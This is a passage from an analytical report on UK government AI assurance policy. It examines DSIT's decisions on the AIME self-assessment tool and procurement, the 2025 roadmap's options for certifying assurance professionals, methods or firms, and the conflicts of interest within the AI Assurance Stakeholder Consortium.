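The responses support DSIT's account of the draft's problems better than its choice of solution. Respondents found the draft too general and parts of it too technical, but they mostly asked DSIT to add routes, simplify the language and supply templates. An overwhelming majority liked the decision tree, which they thought could direct each firm to the relevant questions. DSIT did not explain why a revised AIME with separate routes would have failed. It may have judged that several versions of one tool would be hard to maintain, or that a short guide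 would reach more small firms. Both are reasonable arguments, but DSIT did not make them in its response.

The case against a procurement requirement is weaker. DSIT recorded strong agreement that the requirement would work as an incentive, along with concerns about competition and several proposals for addressing them. It then rejected the requirement because it was not publishing the tool, without considering the proposals. It also did not respond to the request for audits, which had become irrelevant because there would be no answers to audit without the tool.

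DSIT also changed the policy's target over two years. In February 2024 it wanted a minimum standard for companies that sell AI, but the guidance it promised in the response was for small firms that use AI. These firms often have little influence over how the AI was built. For example, a recruitment agency can learn to ask better questions before it buys a CV-screening tool, but it usually cannot retrain the model.

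That left the government's buying power largely unused for this purpose. Under the UK government's *PPN 02/24 (PCR 2015)*, a procurement policy note, central departments may ask bidders about their use of AI, but the questions are optional and for information only. *PPN 017 Improving transparency of AI use in procurement* also applies to central government bodies, and other public buyers, such as councils, can choose whether to follow it. A supplier that manages its AI well gains little from optional questions, whereas one without a Cyber Essentials certificate can lose a contract.

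### What is available instead

DSIT had changed its plans well before it announced the decision. A contract notice published in August 2025 (DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial, 2025) shows that the department was already preparing two pieces of guidance in response to the consultation and expected to publish them that September. One, called "AI Govern", would help organisations govern the AI they deploy. DSIT awarded a contract worth about £67,000 for technical expertise on measuring, evaluating and reducing the risks.

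According to the notice, AI Govern would give "generalisable guidance" to firms in different domains and with different appetites for risk. It would leave out developers, but otherwise it sounds rather like the one-size-fits-all approach that DSIT criticised in AIME. In its December response, three months after the planned publication date, the department still described its guidance for small firms as future work and did not mention AI Govern by name. The document does not appear to have been published under that title.

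Other guidance has appeared in the meantime. *AI Governance for Business* (2026), a report published in March, builds on a framework that helps firms describe each use of AI consistently. The framework had been tested on examples from agriculture, construction, the creative industries and transport, which are BridgeAI's priority sectors. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published in September, is for project teams that may include data scientists, engineers and communications staff. Many of the small firms that found AIME too technical don't have such a team.

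Government support for small businesses has meanwhile moved towards encouraging them to use AI. On 1 December 2026, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced discounts and free training on digital and AI tools from 17 technology and finance firms (*Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses*, 2026). If the offer succeeds, more small firms will use AI that they have little means of checking.

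Universities and certification companies have started to offer help with that. Manchester Metropolitan University's *New charter helps SMEs to adopt AI responsibly* (2026) announced a free initiative in November to help businesses manage the risks of AI. In the same month TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification group separate from TÜV NORD, launched AI Essentials. *TÜV SÜD launches AI Essentials programme for responsible AI use assurance* (Hackett, 2026) described it as an assurance programme to help organisations use AI in a responsible, secure and trustworthy way.

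A buyer could easily assume from the name that AI Essentials is the AI equivalent of Cyber Essentials. A customer whose supplier cites the programme should find out who checked the supplier's answers, what requirements they applied and whether any accreditation covers the work.

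## The 2025 roadmap: certifying the people who assess AI

A company that wants to hire an AI assurance firm has few ways to find out whether the firm is any good. DSIT addressed this problem in the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published on 3 September 2025, eight months after its own deadline. Individuals could already buy certificates in AI assurance, but the department found it hard to judge their quality, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them.

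DSIT also had doubts about assurance tools, citing a World Privacy Forum report as suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. DSIT's earlier market study, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), described the same finding more cautiously. It reported that 38% of the tools in the sample mention, recommend or incorporate problematic metrics, which could include tools that mention such metrics without using them.

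For the market study, researchers also ran focus groups with 35 members of the public. Participants cared as much about who did the assurance as about how it was done, and they would not have trusted assurance that came only from a profit-making developer. They wanted more information about assurance for high-risk uses of AI but considered it unnecessary for lower-risk ones. To judge whether a technology was trustworthy, they looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a kitemark. DSIT hoped that a sign of quality would give customers a similar shortcut when choosing an assurance firm.

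### How big the market is

DSIT estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in Britain in 2024. They employed 12,572 people and produced £1.01 billion of gross value added (GVA), the value of a sector's output minus the goods and services it buys in. Only 84 specialised in AI assurance, and they accounted for £0.36 billion of the GVA. The rest were 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that had adopted AI and built assurance in-house. The £1.01 billion is therefore much more than the value of the independent assurance the roadmap was meant to promote.

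The minister's foreword to the roadmap gives 524 companies, but the introduction credits the 2024 study with identifying "an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms". The number 161 does not appear in the study's main text, and no combination of the study's four categories adds up to it. DSIT may have counted only firms based in Britain rather than all those operating there, but it did not explain the difference. The 524 figure is safer to use because DSIT published a breakdown of it.

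The two forecasts for 2035 are easier to reconcile because they rest on different assumptions. The 2024 study put the market at £6.53 billion, which implies growth of about 18.5% a year. The minister's foreword to the study suggested that this growth would result from government action. But Frontier Economics, the consultancy that did the analysis, says in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* that the market would reach this size if it kept growing at its recent rate, even if many barriers remained.

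The 2025 forecast of £18.8 billion would require the AI assurance market to grow by about 30% a year. The government said in a written statement to Parliament, DSIT's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), that the market could be worth "as much as" that if the country overcame the barriers to widespread AI adoption. The forecast is therefore a best case, and the roadmap does not show how DSIT arrived at it. The figure has since been repeated without that condition, and Computer Weekly applied it to the whole AI market.

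### Certifying or registering individuals

DSIT considered three ways to improve quality and preferred making AI assurance a profession, through either certification or registration. In DSIT's usage, professional certification gives people a chance to develop expertise in a subject, and the government can require accredited trainers to deliver it. For registration, an industry authority assesses a person's existing skills and experience against a professional standard. Teachers, dentists and lawyers have to meet such standards to practise.

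DSIT's model was the UK Cyber Security Council, which has written a Standard of Professional Competence and Commitment for judging people who work in cyber security and recognises specialisms among them. AI assurance had no equivalent standard, so someone would first have to decide what an assessor needs to know.

The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, had done a study for DSIT on the skills of AI auditors. It found that every auditor needs to understand risks, regulation, ethics and the sector concerned, and must be able to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Beyond these shared skills, auditors of governance rely more on leadership and strategy, while technical assessors need a deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. At the company with the applicant-ranking software, one auditor might question the director who signs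 off each release while another recalculates the shortlisting rates from the data. A single certificate for both would have to cover a very broad range of skills, or it would be weak evidence that its holder could do either job.

Groves and colleagues recommended a way round this two months before the roadmap, in a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They wanted certification to consist of modular "tracks", so that someone could qualify in general risk management and then in, say, finance or social media. Their interviewees agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but did not agree on how much of each they need.

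Firms could use certified staff to win business, and people entering the field would know which training was worth paying for. But there was little good training. The Turing researchers found that assurance firms mostly taught auditors in-house because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use. DSIT also expected it to be hard to separate the new profession from data science, cyber security and privacy, which have their own certificates.

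### Certifying methods

Process certification would put a quality mark on a method, such as a way of testing a model's performance. The certifier would check the method against a technical standard. DSIT's example was BSI's Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing service, which assesses a client's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that an AI system performs as intended. BSI uses ISO/IEC TR 24027 to measure bias consistently.

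This option was still far off. DSIT presented certification against the document in its example as something to develop in the future. The document is an ISO technical report, which provides information rather than requirements, so someone would have to write requirements before a certifier could pass or fail anyone. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) called for a first set of recognised certification documents and warned that people were already misusing guidance as a basis for conformity assessment.

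Certifying methods would give customers a clearer idea of what they were buying, and might help British firms sell abroad because the standards are international. The disadvantages are cost and delay. DSIT cited a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. The survey found that certification took six months to a year on average and that the expense kept many firms out. Small assurance firms could face similar problems, but the comparison is loose because the Common Criteria mainly cover products, and a maker may need a new evaluation when a product changes. An assurance firm could use one certified method for many clients and spread the cost.

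DSIT's other, stronger objection is that certifying a method could imply a consensus that does not exist. Suppose a certifier approved a bias audit that compares the shortlisting rates of all male and female applicants. Buyers would reasonably conclude that experts had agreed on this comparison, although other auditors would compare only the qualified applicants. Certification would also discourage the audit firm from improving its method, because a change could require recertification. And assurance firms often combine several methods to suit one client, so certifying each method would not guarantee the quality of the combination.

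### Accrediting firms

The last option was for UKAS to accredit assurance firms. Customers could then look for accredited certifiers in CertCheck, a UKAS database. DSIT cited the UKAS pilot for firms that certify AI management systems as an early example, but thought assurance firms offered too many different services for one set of requirements to cover.

DSIT suggested a more modest alternative, in which an accredited body would certify an assurance firm's own management system. It wrote that this "may therefore be the most feasible way" to improve such firms in the near term. Like any management system certificate, the certificate would not show that the firm's bias audits are correct.

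Accountancy firms can also work to ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance engagements. In ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), Esther Mallowah said that the standard can already apply to AI, although it is debatable whether it is sufficient. It covers how to plan work and gather evidence on many subjects, but it does not define an acceptable level of bias.

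### Why individuals came first

DSIT judged that professionalisation had the greatest potential in the near term and that the market was too immature to benefit fully from the other two options. The lack of standards probably explains most of this judgement. A certifier has to choose a method before certifying a bias audit, whereas an examiner can ask candidates to explain both ways of comparing shortlisting rates and say when they conflict. Assurance firms were also short of skilled staff, so training more people would help even without certification.

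DSIT suggested starting with AI auditors because auditing was relatively mature and auditors provide independent verification. It proposed a code of ethics and a skills framework before any certification, because it thought that setting up a regulated body and a professional standard immediately might be premature.

Even with certification, two auditors could examine the same software and disagree about whether it was biased. Groves and colleagues concluded that certification was "not a silver bullet", and some of their interviewees worried that it would not make practice consistent enough to improve results. The researchers still supported professionalisation, alongside better standards and a strong ethical culture. They expected regulation and market demand to be the main drivers of professionalisation, and saw public procurement as a way to get more organisations to use assurance.

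### The case for certifying products

DSIT dealt with product certification in two sentences, saying that it was "beyond the scope of this work" and that the roadmap's proposals would complement a product scheme "should a regime emerge". It gave no further reason for leaving products out. The exclusion was reasonable, because the roadmap was about the quality of assurance providers and most of the standards needed to certify products were missing. But an employer choosing a CV-screening tool mainly wants to know how well the tool works, and could not learn that from any of the three options.

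The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group had argued in April 2024 for certifying AI systems themselves. It observed that buyers often mistake a management system certificate for a product certificate, and it wanted joint schemes to examine both the organisation and a specific product. It also thought management system certificates might not satisfy new laws on high-risk AI.

The group wanted governments to decide what certification should achieve. AI management standards describe how a company should make decisions but not what it should aim for, and the group did not think standards bodies had the legitimacy to choose those aims. If everyone chooses their own aims, buyers cannot compare certificates. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, had already catalogued more than 170 frameworks for ethical AI.

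Governments would also have to create demand, because certifiers and developers will not invest in a scheme unless they expect customers. The group proposed compulsory certification for high-risk uses and a preference for certified systems in public procurement. Even informal notice from a large public agency, a year or two ahead, would help. DSIT's roadmap contained few such measures. It mainly aimed to improve the supply of assurance, and the department soon abandoned the idea of requiring AIME, its self-assessment tool, in procurement.

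Defence offers a partial example of the alternative. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 interviews with government representatives and industry providers. One government interviewee described an ambition for the government to set the criteria and thresholds, contractors to assure systems against them, and the government to validate the result. A ministry can do this because it is the customer and knows what it needs the system to do. The study also recommends certification schemes for assurance providers, which supports part of DSIT's approach.

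The Toronto group's argument about demand is convincing, but it is less clear that anyone could certify most AI products soon. The group listed unsolved problems, including software that changes gradually, results that vary from one run to the next and systems built on other companies' opaque models. It suggested working around these with impact assessments and continued monitoring after certification. Some of its contributors also stood to gain from certification. The Responsible AI Institute, one of the group's founders, had developed a certification scheme, and a contributor came from Armilla AI, which sells verification and warranties for AI systems.

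### How far this departed from 2021

In 2021 CDEI suggested accrediting narrow certification schemes as a practical first step. It was considering what UKAS could accredit before UKAS could vouch for AI assurance in general. DSIT's preference for certifying people is less of a reversal than it looks, since DSIT was largely concerned with how customers could recognise a good assurance provider of any kind, including one that issues no certificates.

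CDEI's first step, a narrow certification scheme, also went ahead through the UKAS pilot for ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS has since accredited at least four certifiers under that scheme. DSIT still saw accredited management system certification as a near-term way to improve assurance firms. CDEI had already made an AI assurance profession one of six priorities and had discussed chartered status for individuals.

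The government shifted its own effort towards building a profession. CDEI had left the form of professional accreditation for later discussion, but DSIT ranked the options, put the profession first and set up a consortium to build it. The older route has produced results sooner. Companies can already get accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certification, while the new profession still had no agreed skills framework in September 2026.

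### The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium

The consortium started work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, for an initial term of one year. Its chair is Emma McGuigan, a technologist, and its vice-chair is Sharron Gunn, chief executive of BCS. The other founding organisations are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chartered Quality Institute. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, and Adam Leon Smith sit as independent experts. The trade association techUK runs an industry advisory group.

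BCS has divided the work into five streams. By the end of the year, the consortium is due to produce a skills and competencies framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a process for registration, and a statement of the information assessors need from clients. It will also make recommendations on data standards and on the future of the profession. BCS considers a professional register a likely way for people to show that they follow the code. The choice between certification and registration is still open, as is the role of in-house assessors.

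Even a qualified auditor can do little without access to information. To check the applicant-ranking software, an auditor might need past applications, the shortlists and perhaps the model itself. The company may refuse to protect its trade secrets, or it may hand over more personal data than the auditor needs. DSIT hoped that guidelines would make clear, before a contract starts, what information the company should share. It also mentioned secure computing environments where auditors can test a system without taking the data away, and announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new methods of assurance.

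*One year on*, the trade association techUK's announcement of an event on 28 September 2026, described the code, the framework and the information map as still under way. The programme included a session to test the "emerging" framework against practitioners' experience and another on a credible path to professional certification, starting with AI auditing.

By then Britain had a new prime minister, and DSIT, which had convened the consortium, no longer existed. The work seems to have continued. Four days before the techUK event, Emma Logan, the deputy president of BCS, told a conference in Edinburgh that BCS was leading the government's consortium (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*). But both accounts come from organisations that run the project. They are stronger evidence that the work continued than that the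 new ministers will back a certification scheme when the first year ends.

### Members who may later sell the certificates

Several members have a financial interest in the outcome. BCS awards professional qualifications and registrations. Before DSIT wrote the roadmap, BCS had called for AI assurance professionals to be registered. According to BCS, Gunn said at the launch that the profession should ultimately "hold world-class registrations and certifications". *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), by the trade association techUK, lists "certification expertise" among the things BCS brings to the project. BSI sells certification, and UKAS could earn fees from accrediting whoever certifies the new professionals.

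The risk is that members will define competence to suit the courses and certificates they already sell, or make the profession more elaborate than customers need. Evidence of demand may be biased for the same reason. Logan said that four in five BCS members wanted recognised ethical training or certification in AI, but the figure comes from BCS's own survey, and its members are not necessarily the people who buy assurance.

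There are still good reasons to include these organisations. They know how to write standards and run examinations, and a framework designed without UKAS might be impossible to accredit. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, and the two independent experts provide some balance. The code will also be voluntary, so nobody will have to join a register to work.

BCS's launch announcement and its description of the five streams mention no rules on conflicts of interest. ISO/IEC 17024, the accreditation standard for bodies that certify people, requires them to manage threats to their impartiality. But it governs how a body runs its certification, and would not stop that body from helping to write the skills framework beforehand. The consortium could reduce the risk by publishing its drafts for comment and by letting any competent body certify against the finished framework. Groves and colleagues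 found no agreement among their interviewees about who should issue such certificates, which is another reason why the choice of consortium members should not settle the question.
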